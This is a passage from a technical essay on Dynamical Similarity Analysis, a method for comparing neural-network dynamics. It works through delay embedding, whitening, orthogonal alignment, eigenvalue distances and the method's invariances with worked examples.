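and the trace and determinant of M determine both eigenvalues. The test fails if some other unit never influences the recorded one, directly or indirectly. It can also fail in a fully connected network whose weights happen to match, although Klus and Zhu note that a small change to suitable weights repairs this.

For nonlinear systems, the usual justification is Takens' theorem, which implies that 2m + 1 delayed copies of a typical observable determine the state of a smooth, invertible system with an m-dimensional state space. *On the Spectral Equivalence of Koopman Operators through Delay Embedding* (Susuki, Sako and Hikihara, 2017) shows that if the system also preserves a probability distribution, the dynamics of the delay vectors have the same Koopman spectrum as the original. But this result concerns the full Koopman operator, which acts on every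 function of the delay vector, including squares and products of its entries. DSA fits only linear functions, and the delay vector may determine the state through a function that no linear fit can reproduce.

Ostrow and colleagues trained an ordinary recurrent network and a gated one to produce sine waves, then compared them. DSA scored the two networks as highly similar only when the data were delay-embedded. Procrustes analysis did not score them as highly similar even with the delay embedding.

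### Why the power spectrum determines the fit

Assume for the moment that the recording is long and *stationary*, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, and that every channel has mean zero. Before any rescaling or truncation, the fitted matrix is

A = C₁C₀⁻¹, where C₀ = E[z(t)z(t)ᵀ] and C₁ = E[z(t+1)z(t)ᵀ].

Here E is the average over time. The entries of z(t) are values of x at different times, so with τ = 1 every block of C₀ and C₁ is an autocovariance

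R(k) = E[x(t+k)x(t)ᵀ]

for some lag k between −p and p. The principal directions and singular values come from C₀ too, so rescaling and truncation bring in no further information. The whole of A is a function of R(0), R(1), …, R(p). Arbabi and Mezić use the same kind of lagged products to construct the matrix in their convergence proof.

The Fourier transform of R gives the power spectrum of each channel and the cross-spectra between channels. Two stationary recordings with the same power spectra and cross-spectra therefore give the same A, even if different rules produced them. Randomising the phases of a recording in the same way for all channels leaves A unchanged, so phase-randomised surrogates are a useful control.

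An original calculation with the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x) shows how much this can hide. Write x = (1 − cos φ)/2. Then 4x(1 − x) = sin²φ = (1 − cos 2φ)/2, so each step doubles the angle φ. In the long run φ is uniformly distributed, and x has mean 1/2 and variance 1/8. The covariance between x now and x after k steps is

R(k) = ¼ E[cos φ cos(2ᵏφ)] = 0 for every k ≥ 1,

because different harmonics of a uniform angle are uncorrelated. White noise of variance 1/8 has the same autocovariances. For both, after subtracting the mean, the best linear prediction of the next value is 0, and the rest of A merely moves the old values down the stack. A perfectly deterministic system and pure noise get the same matrix at any number of delays. Truncation makes matters worse here. All p singular values are equal in the limit, so at a lower rank sampling error decides which directions the fit keeps.

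The recording still contains the information needed to predict the next x. Since x(t+1) = 4x(t) − 4x(t)² is linear in x and x², a linear model would predict it perfectly if x² were added as a channel. The PyPI package can use nonlinear observables like x² through a separate library, PyKoopman, but the standard DSA fit doesn't include them.

The assumption about the mean needs care, because the code listed in Ostrow and Murphy's notebook does not subtract it. With one copy of the logistic map's x, the uncentred fit is

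E[x(t+1)x(t)] / E[x(t)²] = (1/4)/(3/8) = 2/3.

This apparent persistence comes entirely from the mean. Noise with mean 1/2 and variance 1/8 also gives 2/3. Firing rates are never negative, so uncentred recordings of neurons can share such a component without sharing any dynamics. Subtracting each channel's mean over all trials before fitting removes the problem.

Short trials that start away from the attractor are not stationary. The fit still depends only on averages of products of measurements at most p steps apart, but these averages depend on where the trials started and how long they lasted. Two recordings of the same network with different starting states can therefore give different matrices.

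### Whitening and invertible remixing of units

*Whitening* rescales data so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Ostrow and colleagues note in their supplement that the time courses in V are whitened. The PyPI documentation likewise describes the standard fit as ridge regression on whitened delay embeddings, and the code in Ostrow and Murphy's notebook fits A to V.

This makes DSA less sensitive to coordinates than its alignment step alone would suggest. Suppose we replace the channels x with Mx, where M is any invertible matrix. The new Hankel matrix is HN, where N is an invertible matrix built from p copies of Mᵀ. The columns of HN span the same space as those of H. The columns of V form an orthonormal basis of that space, and so do the columns of the new V, so

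V_new = VQ and A_new = QᵀAQ,

where Q is a rotation or reflection. The alignment step removes exactly this kind of change, so the distance is zero. The argument needs every direction in H to have nonzero variance, and it needs full rank. It does not need infinite data, and it still holds with a ridge penalty.

For someone comparing two animals this is mostly welcome, since the gain of each electrode and the mixture of neurons it picks up are accidents of the recording. But whitening also removes differences that a neuroscientist may care about, such as the temporary amplification that set the decaying oval matrix apart from the decaying circle matrix in the first section. An original calculation gives the distance between these two 2 × 2 matrices when independent noise drives each system:

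| Fit | Noise in the oval system | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | any that reaches every direction | 0.29 |
| Whitened | equal in all directions | 0.06 |
| Whitened | squeezed in the same way as the oval | 0 |

The noise in the circle system is always equal in all directions. For the middle row, whitening reduces the oval's ratio of length to width from 4 to about 1.5. In general, a whitened fit to stationary data can't amplify anything, because every direction has variance 1 both now and at the next step, and the part that A predicts can't have more variance than the total. The PyPI documentation recommends alignment over rotations and reflections to compare transients as well as eigenvalues. After whitening, the remaining transients depend partly on the noise, so a difference in noise can look like a difference in amplification.

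Truncation breaks the invariance to remixing, because the principal directions depend on variance. Suppose a network has four units, and one pair traces a circle at 0.1 radians per step while the other does so at 1 radian per step. If the slow pair has the larger variance, the rank-2 fit is a rotation by 0.1 radians. Multiplying the fast pair's activity by a large constant doesn't change the dynamics, but the rank-2 fit becomes a rotation by 1 radian, and the angular distance between the two fits is 0.9 radians, or about 52 degrees. Reducing the channels to two principal components before the delay embedding has the same effect, so anyone who uses either step should put the units on comparable scales first.

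The notebook's code offers *reduced-rank regression* as an alternative. It keeps all np whitened coordinates as inputs but restricts the predictions to a limited number of dimensions, choosing the most predictable ones instead of those with the most variance. This preserves the invariance to invertible remixing. Ostrow and colleagues call their fit "reduced-rank regression", but the code's default is principal component regression, the truncated fit described above. Reduced-rank regression takes more computation because, with 10 components and 75 copies, the alignment step works with 750 × 750 matrices instead of 100 × 100.

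### A curved change of coordinates is a change of observable

Whitening can't undo a nonlinear change of coordinates. Let h be a conjugacy from one system to another, and suppose we record the coordinates of the second system. The i-th channel is then the observable hᵢ, the i-th coordinate of h, evaluated on a state of the first system. Comparing the two systems therefore amounts to comparing two recordings of the first system made with different observables. By the argument about second moments, the fit depends on the power spectrum of each set of observables, and a nonlinear h usually changes that spectrum.

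The logistic map again gives a small example. Let c = 1 − 2x, and compare the observable c with y = c + 0.4c². The slope of y as a function of c stays between 0.2 and 1.8, so this is a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. In terms of the angle, c is cos φ and y is cos φ + 0.2 cos 2φ plus a constant. After one step, cos φ has become cos 2φ, which overlaps with the second term of the old y. The correlation between successive values is 0 for c but

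0.1/0.52 ≈ 0.19

for y. With one copy and the mean removed, the fitted A changes from 0 to 0.19, although the dynamics are the same. So the logistic map can get the same A as noise in one coordinate, and a different A from itself in another.

Rank matters just as much. Consider a point that moves round a circle by θ radians per step, recorded as

(cos φ, sin φ),

and the same motion on a circle bent into four dimensions,

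(cos φ, sin φ, ½ cos 2φ, ½ sin 2φ).

The two systems are smoothly conjugate because the angle φ determines the state of each and moves the same way in both. The next calculation is also original. The first two coordinates of the bent circle each have variance 1/2, and the last two each have variance 1/8. A rank-2 fit keeps only the first two, so both fitted matrices are the rotation by θ and the distance between them is 0.

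At rank 4, the bent circle's whitened matrix has two blocks, a rotation by θ and a rotation by 2θ. The flat circle has nothing further to contribute, because delayed copies of cos φ and sin φ are combinations of cos φ and sin φ. Ostrow and colleagues allow the smaller matrix to be padded with zeros. The alignment can match the rotation by θ, but the unmatched rotation by 2θ has Frobenius norm √2, and no other alignment does better. The distance is therefore

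√2, or as an angle, arccos(2/(2·√2)) = 45°.

This result does not depend on θ. Using more delays changes neither distance.

A low-rank fit doesn't always remove the difference between the two systems. If the factor ½ in the bent circle were 2, the second pair would have the larger variance, so the rank-2 fit would be a rotation by 2θ and the two systems would differ at rank 2 as well.

The notebook's code does not automatically give 45 degrees for the rank-4 comparison. Without delays, the flat circle has only two columns, and the code raises an error because the matrices differ in size, even though it has a setting for padding. With delays, there are enough columns, but those beyond the second contain only rounding error or measurement noise, which whitening scales up to the same variance as the real signal. The user has to notice where the singular values drop to almost zero, cut the rank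 there, and pad the matrix by hand.

### When the fitted eigenvalues converge

The fit does recover Koopman eigenvalues in some cases. Arbabi and Mezić consider an ergodic system and an observable f that is a combination of k eigenfunctions, so that f, Kf, …, K^(k−1)f span a space that K maps into itself. They prove that with k copies, the eigenvalues of the fit converge to the corresponding Koopman eigenvalues as the recording grows longer, for almost every starting state. A second result extends this to trajectories that start elsewhere in the attractor's basin, if f is continuous. The second result covers the eigenvalues of motion on the attractor, such as the frequency of a limit cycle, but not the rates at which activity approaches the attractor. Those rates are the main thing to compare when two networks settle at fixed points.

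A typical observable on a limit cycle contains infinitely many harmonics, so a finite k is only an approximation. Mezić (2020), in *On Numerical Approximations of the Koopman Operator*, proves a weaker kind of convergence for delay-based fits when the spectrum consists of eigenvalues. Roughly, the computed eigenvalues eventually satisfy the eigenvalue equation with a small error. He also gives a mixing map for which the general approach fails.

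The failure arises because, as one adds observables, the fitted operator's effect on any given observable can converge to the right answer while its eigenvalues do not (Colbrook, Drmač and Horning, 2025, *An Introductory Guide to Koopman Learning*). Some eigenvalues can gather at points outside the true spectrum, a problem known as *spectral pollution*. *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) stresses that this comes from replacing an infinite-dimensional operator with a finite matrix, not from numerical instability, and that it can happen even when the Koopman operator is normal.

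The coin-tossing system from the previous section is an extreme case. Its true spectrum lies on the circle |λ| = 1, but the fitted eigenvalues are all 0, and adding delays only produces more zeros.

Colbrook and colleagues recommend checking each eigenvalue by its *residual*, which measures how badly the supposed eigenfunction obeys its own equation. For a fitted eigenvalue λ, take a vector g with gᵀA = λgᵀ. The residual is

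√( Σ |gᵀv(t+1) − λgᵀv(t)|² / Σ |gᵀv(t)|² ).

The relative error is 0 for an exact eigenfunction, and finding it takes no more computation than the fit. For the coin system it is 1, which means the error is as large as the observable.

For stationary data, the whitened coordinates have the same variance at every step and the prediction errors are uncorrelated with the predictions, so the residual simplifies to √(1 − |λ|²). An eigenvalue of 0.9 therefore always has a residual of about 0.44, even when it reflects genuine decay in a noisy network, because noise makes the next value partly unpredictable. We therefore can't tell from a large residual whether the decay is real or an artefact of the fit.

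Even clean linear data can produce doubtful eigenvalues. Colbrook and colleagues fit DMD to a simulation of a linearised fluid flow and kept 26 directions. Only three of the 26 eigenvalues had residuals below 10⁻⁶, and only seven below 10⁻⁵. They call the uncritical use of all computed eigenvalues a common mistake in the DMD literature. DSA aligns the whole matrix, so it has no step that drops doubtful eigenvalues. If a researcher drops them by hand, the remaining eigenvalues may miss parts of the true spectrum.

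Choosing the rank is therefore a compromise. In *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025) warn that too high a rank adds spurious components to the comparison and too low a rank loses essential information. Their method, fastDSA, chooses the rank automatically. A mixing system such as the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos, has no correct finite rank. Arbabi and Mezić note that in such cases each new delay of a typical observable adds a dimension, so no finite linear system describes the evolution exactly.

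Ostrow and colleagues chose the number of delays and the rank to fit the dynamics well without too much computation. Prediction accuracy is a sensible guide if it is calculated only on the newest measurement. With τ = 1, the next delay vector contains one new measurement and p − 1 that are already in the present vector. A full-rank fit to white noise with 75 delayed copies therefore predicts 74/75 of the next vector's variance, or about 99%, even though it predicts none of the new measurement.

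The notebook's code keeps one component too few when it chooses the rank by explained variance. Given a target such as 95%, it finds the first component at which the running total passes the target and uses that component's position as the rank. Python counts positions from 0, so if three components are needed, the code keeps two. For an oscillation, this can remove one of the two directions that a rotation requires, leaving a fit that can't rotate at that frequency, so it is safer to set the rank as an explicit number.

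## Comparing two fitted matrices

The fit leaves one r × r matrix for each system. Call them A and B. The *DSA distance* between them is

d(A, B) = min ‖A − CBC⁻¹‖ over all orthogonal C,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For an orthogonal matrix, C⁻¹ is just the transpose Cᵀ.

The product CBC⁻¹ converts a state from A's coordinates to B's, applies B for one step and converts the result back. The product CB omits the first conversion, which can turn decay into growth. For the decaying and the doubling matrix in the first section's example, the smallest difference is 0 with CB and 2.01 with CBC⁻¹.

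The one-sided problem is ordinary Procrustes analysis, which has a closed-form solution, used in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021). The two-sided problem has no closed-form solution in general, so DSA has to search for C.

### Searching over rotations and reflections

An orthogonal r × r matrix has r(r − 1)/2 degrees of freedom, which is 4,950 at rank 100. Ostrow and colleagues search over them by gradient descent, using the *Cayley transform*

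C = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹,

where S is skew-symmetric, meaning that Sᵀ = −S. Whatever numbers S contains, C is orthogonal, so the optimiser can change S freely and never has to repair C. In the plane, S has a single free entry s, and C turns the plane through an angle of 2 arctan s.

The Cayley transform produces only rotations (determinant +1), and no continuous path through the orthogonal matrices connects these to reflections (determinant −1). Ostrow and colleagues therefore describe a second search that combines C with a fixed reflection swapping two coordinates, and they keep the smaller of the two results.

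Leaving out the search over reflections can produce a large error. Let A rotate the plane by 0.1 radians per step and let B do the same in the opposite direction. A reflection turns one into the other, so the distance is 0, but a search over rotations alone returns 2√2 sin 0.1, or about 0.28. This pair is a quick test for any implementation. One of the solvers that Behrad and colleagues propose for fastDSA forces C to be a rotation in its last step. If it has found a reflection, it flips the sign of one column of a factor of C, which changes the alignment.

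Gradient descent can also stop too early, because the problem is not convex. For A = diag(0.9, 0.5) and B = diag(0.5, 0.9), the gradient at C = I is exactly zero. The score there is 0.57, but a 90-degree rotation would reduce it to 0. Starting from a random C avoids this problem. Ostrow and colleagues found that the score levelled off in under 200 iterations at a learning rate of 0.01, while the released package defaults to 1,500 iterations at 0.005.

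Behrad and colleagues tested how often each solver finds a distance of zero when the true distance is zero. They generated symmetric matrices of sizes from 2 to 256, paired each with a rotated copy, and counted a score below 0.001 as a success. Their preferred solver, which lets C deviate slightly from orthogonality and repeatedly corrects it, succeeded more often than DSA's own solver at every size. The success rates of their other two solvers fell quickly above size 2. So even for noise-free matrices, a score somewhat above zero may only mean that the solver failed to find the minimum.

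Since every C gives an upper bound on the distance, it makes sense to run the search from several starting points and keep the smallest score. A lower bound is also cheap to compute. Split each matrix into its symmetric part (A + Aᵀ)/2 and its skew-symmetric part (A − Aᵀ)/2. An orthogonal C transforms the two parts separately, and the squared distance is the sum of their contributions. For each part, the best conceivable alignment matches sorted values, so

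d(A, B)² ≥ Σ(αᵢ − βᵢ)² + Σ(σᵢ − τᵢ)²,

where αᵢ and βᵢ are the sorted eigenvalues of the symmetric parts, and σᵢ and τᵢ are the sorted singular values of the skew-symmetric parts. If the optimiser reaches this bound, it has found the true minimum. If a gap remains, either the search has failed or no single C is best for both parts.

### The angular version

Expanding the square gives

‖A − CBCᵀ‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, CBCᵀ⟩,

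where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and adds up the results. The norms do not depend on C, so the C that minimises the distance also maximises the inner product. It therefore minimises the angle

θ = arccos( ⟨A, CBCᵀ⟩ / (‖A‖‖B‖) )

as well, and one search serves both versions. Chen and colleagues have the angular version in mind when they describe DSA as maximising the cosine similarity of two system matrices.

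The angle ignores the overall scale of a matrix. The angle between 0.9I and 0.5I is 0, although activity takes 6.6 steps to halve under the first and one step under the second. The angle between 0.9I and 1.1I is also 0, although all activity decays under the first and grows without limit under the second. Because the package uses the angle by default, anyone with a hypothesis about time constants should also compute the Euclidean score.

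In principle the angle runs from 0 to π, but the upper half of the range is almost always empty. Averaged over all orthogonal C, CBCᵀ equals I times the mean of B's eigenvalues. The best C does at least as well as the average, so

cos θ ≥ tr(A) tr(B) / (r‖A‖‖B‖).

If the two traces have the same sign, θ can't exceed 90 degrees, so an angle of 60 degrees is large even though it is only a third of the nominal maximum of 180 degrees.

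### What the restriction to orthogonal matrices costs

Two matrices A and B are linearly similar if B = CAC⁻¹ for some invertible C. Ostrow and colleagues call the smallest difference between B and CAC⁻¹ over all such C a natural measure of similarity. To make the optimisation easier, they restrict C to orthogonal matrices in their own distance, which also changes which systems count as the same.

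| Kind of matching | What two matched matrices must share | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues only | Eigenvalues, with repetitions | Jordan structure, singular values, angles between eigenvectors |
| Linear similarity | Eigenvalues and Jordan structure | Singular values, angles between eigenvectors |
| Orthogonal similarity | All of these | The orientation of the coordinate axes |

*Jordan structure* describes how repeated eigenvalues are linked. The memory that holds two numbers and the integrator that adds one number to the other have the same eigenvalues but different Jordan structures. *Singular values* are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. The largest singular value is the maximum factor by which activity can grow in one step.

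For 2 × 2 matrices the DSA distance does have a formula, which one can derive from the split into symmetric and skew-symmetric parts. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), let

m = (a + d)/2, w = |b − c|/2, k = ½√((a − d)² + (b + c)²).

Here m is the average of the two eigenvalues, w measures rotation and k measures unequal stretching. A rotation or reflection can align the two parts independently, so the lower bound above is exact:

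d² = 2[(m − m′)² + (w − w′)² + (k − k′)²],

where the primes mark the second matrix. The eigenvalues are m ± √(k² − w²). They depend on w and k only through k² − w², so w and k can both grow without changing the eigenvalues, and the DSA distance registers that growth.

Consider the matrices diag(0.9, 0.5) and N, where N has rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.5). Both have eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and the shear with rows (1, −2.5) and (0, 1) turns the first into the second. They are the same linear system in different coordinates. But w is 0 for the first matrix and 0.5 for N, while k is 0.2 for the first and about 0.539 for N, so

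d² = 2(0.25 + 0.115) = 0.729 and d = 0.854.

The matrices diag(0.9, 0.5) and diag(0.95, 0.3) have different eigenvalues, so no invertible change of basis C turns one into the other. Yet their distance is only √(0.05² + 0.2²) = 0.206, a quarter of the distance between the two descriptions of one system.

diag(0.9, 0.5) and N still differ in that only N can temporarily amplify activity. The 1 in N is a feedforward link from the second unit to the first. If the second unit starts at 1 and the first at 0, the length of the activity vector rises to 1.12, 1.42 and 1.52 before it starts to fall, whereas under diag(0.9, 0.5) it only falls. The eigenvectors of N are 22 degrees apart instead of 90, and its largest singular value is 1.40, although both its eigenvalues are below 1. The 0.854 is the more informative number for a claim about amplification in the original units, but it is misleading for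 a claim about conjugacy, because the two matrices are conjugate.

These numbers apply only to the alignment step. If the second recording is a sheared copy of the first, a full-rank whitened fit removes the shear before alignment. For nonlinear changes of coordinates, the restriction to orthogonal maps matters even without truncation or noise. Godara and colleagues point out that the map of observables induced by a conjugacy is usually not orthogonal. For example, with ordinary length as the measure, even h(x) = ax + b induces an orthogonal map only if |a| = 1.

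### Why allowing any invertible C is no simple cure

Suppose we drop the restriction and minimise over every invertible C. Let J have rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9), and compare it with 0.9I. If C multiplies the first coordinate by ε, then CJC⁻¹ has rows (0.9, ε) and (0, 0.9), so its distance from 0.9I is ε. We can make ε as small as we like, so the infimum is 0, although no C attains it.

If we instead transform 0.9I to match J, the difference is always 1, because C(0.9I)C⁻¹ is 0.9I for every C. The score is therefore 0 or 1, depending on which matrix we transform.

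Taking the larger of the two directed distances would restore symmetry but not the triangle inequality, which requires the distance between two points to be no longer than any route through a third. Let D = diag(0.91, 0.9). The matrix with rows (0.91, 1) and (0, 0.9) is linearly similar to D and differs from J by 0.01, so transforming D brings it within 0.01 of J. Transforming J also brings it within 0.01 of D, because rescaling one coordinate enough makes J's off-diagonal entry negligible, leaving only the difference between 0.91 and 0.9. D and 0.9I are 0.01 apart in both directions. The route from J to 0.9I through D therefore has length at most 0.02, while the direct distance is 1.

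This happens because an invertible C can stretch or shrink differences between matrices, while an orthogonal C preserves their size. An invertible C also makes it easier to fit noise, since the optimiser can squeeze one direction by a factor of a thousand. Williams and colleagues found, for measures of shape, that more flexible alignments need more data before the score settles. Matching eigenvalues is a safer way to ignore shears, provided one accepts that it also ignores Jordan structure and so puts J and 0.9I at distance 0.

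### Normal matrices and the distance between eigenvalues

Ostrow and colleagues prove that for normal matrices DSA reduces to a comparison of eigenvalues. The comparison uses the *2-Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far one must move one collection of points to turn it into another. Give each of the r eigenvalues of A and B a weight of 1/r. The distance is then

W₂ = √( (1/r) Σ |λᵢ − μ_π(i)|² ),

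where λᵢ and μᵢ are the eigenvalues of A and B, and π is the one-to-one matching that makes the sum smallest.

The proof replaces each matrix by the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues, which is possible because a normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors. What remains is to choose an alignment P between the two sets of eigenvectors. The inner product to be maximised depends on P only through the squared sizes of its entries, and it depends on these linearly. They form a table in which every row and every column sums to 1. A linear function on the set of such tables reaches its maximum at a corner, and by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem the corners are the permutations. So the best alignment matches eigenvalues one to one, and

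d(A, B) = √r · W₂.

At rank r = 100, the factor √r is 10, so Wasserstein and Euclidean DSA scores are on different scales unless the software normalises both the same way.

The theorem is exact if C can be any *unitary* matrix, the complex counterpart of an orthogonal matrix. DSA uses real matrices, and a real matrix with complex eigenvalues has complex eigenvectors, which a real C can't pair arbitrarily. Suppose A and B are normal, A has eigenvalues 1 ± 0.1i and 0, and B has eigenvalues ±0.1i and 1. The matching with the smallest sum of squared distances pairs 1 + 0.1i with 1, 1 − 0.1i with −0.1i, and 0 with 0.1i. That sum is 0.01 + 1 + 0.01 = 1.02, so the distance with unitary C is about 1.010.

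This matching splits the pair 1 ± 0.1i, and a real C has to treat the two members alike. A rotates activity around one axis in three-dimensional space and B rotates activity around another. If t is the cosine of the angle between these axes after alignment, the best squared DSA distance for a given t between 0 and 1 is

1.04 + 2t² − 0.04t.

The minimum, at t = 0.01, gives a DSA distance of about 1.020. The discrepancy here is only 1%. It is zero whenever some best matching sends every complex pair in either matrix to a complex pair or two real eigenvalues in the other.

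For normal matrices, the eigenvectors contribute nothing to the comparison, because one can always turn one set of perpendicular directions into another. Ostrow and colleagues present DSA as a comparison of eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues, but it compares eigenvectors only to the extent that the fitted matrices are non-normal.

For non-normal matrices, either score can be much larger than the other. The table lists some pairs and gives the eigenvalue distance as √r · W₂, which puts it on the same scale as DSA.

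| A, by rows | B, by rows | Eigenvalue distance | DSA distance | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0), (0, 0.5) | (0.9, 1), (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0.854 | 36° |
| (0.9, 0), (0, 0.5) | (0.95, 0), (0, 0.3) | 0.206 | 0.206 | 12° |
| (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) | (0.9, 1), (0, 0.9) | 0 | 1 | 38° |
| (0.9, 0), (0, 0.9) | (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) | 0.566 | 0.566 | 0° |
| (0.5, 1), (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 1), (0.0001, 0.5) | 0.0141 | 0.0001 | under 0.01° |

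The last row is the earlier example of eigenvalues that are very sensitive to error. DSA is the steadier score in such cases because an error in a fitted matrix can't change the Euclidean DSA distance by more than the size of the error.

Behrad and colleagues built a nonlinear test case with two systems that have identical eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. Their alignment-based methods separated the two groups of simulations, but a method that compares only eigenvalues had difficulty. The eigenvalue method also used a different, kernel-based fit, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of how the matrices are compared.

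### When fitted matrices are nearly normal

A convenient measure is the *departure from normality*,

δ(A) = √( ‖A‖² − Σ|λᵢ|² ),

which is 0 exactly when A is normal. For N it is √(2.06 − 1.06) = 1. Every matrix A lies within δ(A) of a normal matrix with the same eigenvalues. With unitary C, the DSA distance and the eigenvalue distance therefore differ by at most δ(A) + δ(B). If both departures are small compared with the distances under discussion, matching eigenvalues gives nearly the same answer with no risk of a failed search.

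Whitening makes it easy to recognise one case in which A is normal. Whitened stationary data have unit variance in every direction, both now and one step later. If A also maps each vector exactly to the next, it must preserve this variance, so it is orthogonal and therefore normal. Clean recordings of steady oscillations are close to this case, as long as the chosen rank keeps both dimensions of every rotation.

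Noise increases the fitted matrix's departure from normality. The 3 × 3 matrix fitted earlier to the coin-tossing system is the extreme case. All its eigenvalues are 0, so its departure from normality equals its norm, √2.

### Options in the released code

The PyPI documentation, under the heading *Generalized DSA*, lists the angular and Euclidean scores and a Wasserstein distance on either the eigenvalues or the singular values. The text and the example code use different names for the setting that selects this distance (`compare_method` and `score_method`), so users should check which one their version accepts.

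Comparing eigenvalues is suitable for testing smooth conjugacy within one basin of attraction, subject to the conditions given earlier. The documentation recommends it to anyone who cares only about topological conjugacy, but that advice is too simple. The maps x → x/2 and x → x/3 are topologically conjugate but have different fitted eigenvalues, while the two-number memory and the integrator have the same eigenvalues but are not conjugate.

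A distance between eigenvalues is more practical than a test of equality because, as Redman and colleagues note, one fit may have more eigenvalues than the other, which makes strict equality impossible. Finding the best matching is a standard assignment problem, which *Koopman Learning with Episodic Memory* (2023) solves by linear sum assignment to compare present data with a memory of past data. That method also compares the *Koopman modes*, the weights of each eigenfunction in the recorded channels, so the same observables must evolve in similar ways for two datasets to count as similar. Modes can be compared directly only if the two recordings have the same channels, and two separately trained networks do not share channels.

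The singular-value option needs more caution because singular values stay the same even when C acts on only one side of a matrix. The decaying matrix and the doubling matrix at the start of this section both have singular values 2 and 0.1, so this option gives a distance of 0 between them.

For networks with known inputs, the package includes InputDSA, which fits

v(t+1) = Av(t) + Bu(t),

where u is the input and B is now the matrix that feeds it into the state. One setting compares only the two A matrices, and another only the two input matrices. A joint setting compares *controllability matrices*, which list B, AB, A²B and so on, and so record where an input sends the state after one step, two steps and so on. A change of coordinates multiplies this whole list by C on the left, so the joint comparison is an ordinary one-sided Procrustes problem with a closed-form solution. *Analyzing the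 Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) splits the resulting distance into a term for the intrinsic dynamics and a term for the routing of inputs. The method presupposes that the inputs to the two systems correspond channel by channel.

### In what sense the distance is a metric

The DSA distance is a metric on *equivalence classes* of matrices, where each class contains a matrix and everything orthogonally similar to it. A metric is a distance that is zero only between identical points, is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality. The DSA distance does not meet the first condition on individual matrices, because any matrix is at distance 0 from its rotated copies. Ostrow and colleagues state that d(A, B) = 0 exactly when A = B, which is true if A and B are classes but false if they are matrices.

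The general result is in the supplement to *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. If the allowed transformations form a group and each preserves distances, the smallest distance over the group is a metric on the resulting classes. For DSA, suppose C₁ is the best alignment of B with A, and C₂ the best alignment of a third matrix E with B. Then C₁C₂ is also orthogonal, so it is a permissible alignment of E with A, and

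d(A, E) ≤ ‖A − C₁BC₁ᵀ‖ + ‖C₁(B − C₂EC₂ᵀ)C₁ᵀ‖ = d(A, B) + d(B, E).

The last step can remove C₁ from the second term only because C₁ is orthogonal and so does not change the norm. *Alignment Distances on Systems of Bags* (2017) had already defined a distance between linear dynamical systems by minimising over orthogonal matrices, and explicitly presented it as a distance between equivalence classes.

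The angular version is a metric on larger classes, which also group together matrices that differ by a positive factor. It is undefined for the zero matrix. Eigenvalue matching gives a metric on lists of eigenvalues.

The triangle inequality matters for clustering because, as Williams and colleagues explain, it means that two networks that are both close to a third can't be far from each other. But the inequality applies to the exact minimum, which an optimiser may not reach. A simple check is to compare d(A, B) with d(B, A), since their exact values are equal. If the optimiser returns 0.30 for the first and 0.45 for the second, the second search missed the minimum, and the true distance is at most 0.30.

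The points in this metric space are fitted matrices, not networks, so a single recording can give two different points. For example, the rank-2 and rank-4 fits to the bent circle of the previous section come from the same recording, but they are √2 apart once the rank-2 matrix is padded with zeros.

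## Testing which changes the whole method ignores

DSA's alignment step ignores only rotations and reflections, but whitening at full rank makes the whole method ignore every invertible linear remixing of the channels. Published tests seem to contradict each other on whether DSA also ignores nonlinear changes.

### The invariance class of the fit and the alignment together

Assume again that the recording is stationary, that every channel has mean zero, and that the fit keeps every direction with nonzero variance. In terms of the delay vectors' covariances C₀ and C₁ from the section on fitting, the whitened fit is

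A = C₀^(−1/2) C₁ C₀^(−1/2).

For two recordings with delay vectors of the same size, the DSA distance is zero exactly when some invertible matrix N satisfies

C₀′ = N C₀ Nᵀ and C₁′ = N C₁ Nᵀ,

where the primes mark the second recording. If A′ = QAQᵀ for an orthogonal Q, then N = C₀′^(1/2) Q C₀^(−1/2) satisfies both conditions, and the same formula solved for Q gives the converse.

These conditions don't involve the rule that generated the data, its fixed points or a map between state spaces, so the invariance class doesn't match conjugacy. It includes unrelated systems that happen to have the same second moments and leaves out most nonlinear changes of coordinates.

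| Change to one recording | Does DSA ignore it? | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or renumbering the units | Yes, at any rank | The fit: the time courses in V stay the same |
| Adding units that are linear combinations of the others | Yes, if the fit drops directions with zero variance | Whitening |
| Invertible linear remixing of units | Yes at full rank, not always after truncation | Whitening, then alignment |
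| A nonlinear function applied to each unit | Not in general | The fit: it uses only linear functions of the measurements |
| A smooth nonlinear change of coordinates | Not in general | The same |
| A change of speed | No, but the score may barely move | The fixed time step of the fit |
| Different noise driving the system | Not in general | Whitening |
| More measurement noise | Not in general | The fit |
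| Phase randomisation, the same for all channels | Yes | The fit: it uses only second moments |
| Playing a single-channel recording backwards | Yes | The same |

The last row follows because the autocovariance of a single channel is the same in both directions of time. Each value of the logistic map determines the next, but in a reversed recording each value can be followed by either of two others. The reversed recording therefore doesn't obey a deterministic rule, yet its distance from the original is zero.

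A change of speed alters the fit, but the size of the effect depends on the sampling rate. If a point moves round a circle at 0.1 radians per step, doubling its speed gives an angular DSA distance of 0.1 radians, out of a practical maximum of about 1.57. If it moves at 1 radian per step, doubling its speed gives a distance of 1 radian. The angular distance can also be zero when the speed changes, as it is between 0.9I and 0.81I, because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of a matrix.

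Measurement noise shrinks the fitted matrix. Suppose two channels carry a clean rotation and we add independent noise with the same variance as the signal. With one copy of the measurements, the fit is half the rotation matrix. The Euclidean distance between this fit and the clean one is 0.71, and the angle between them is 0. With several copies, the noise also adds its own directions, so the angle can be greater than 0.

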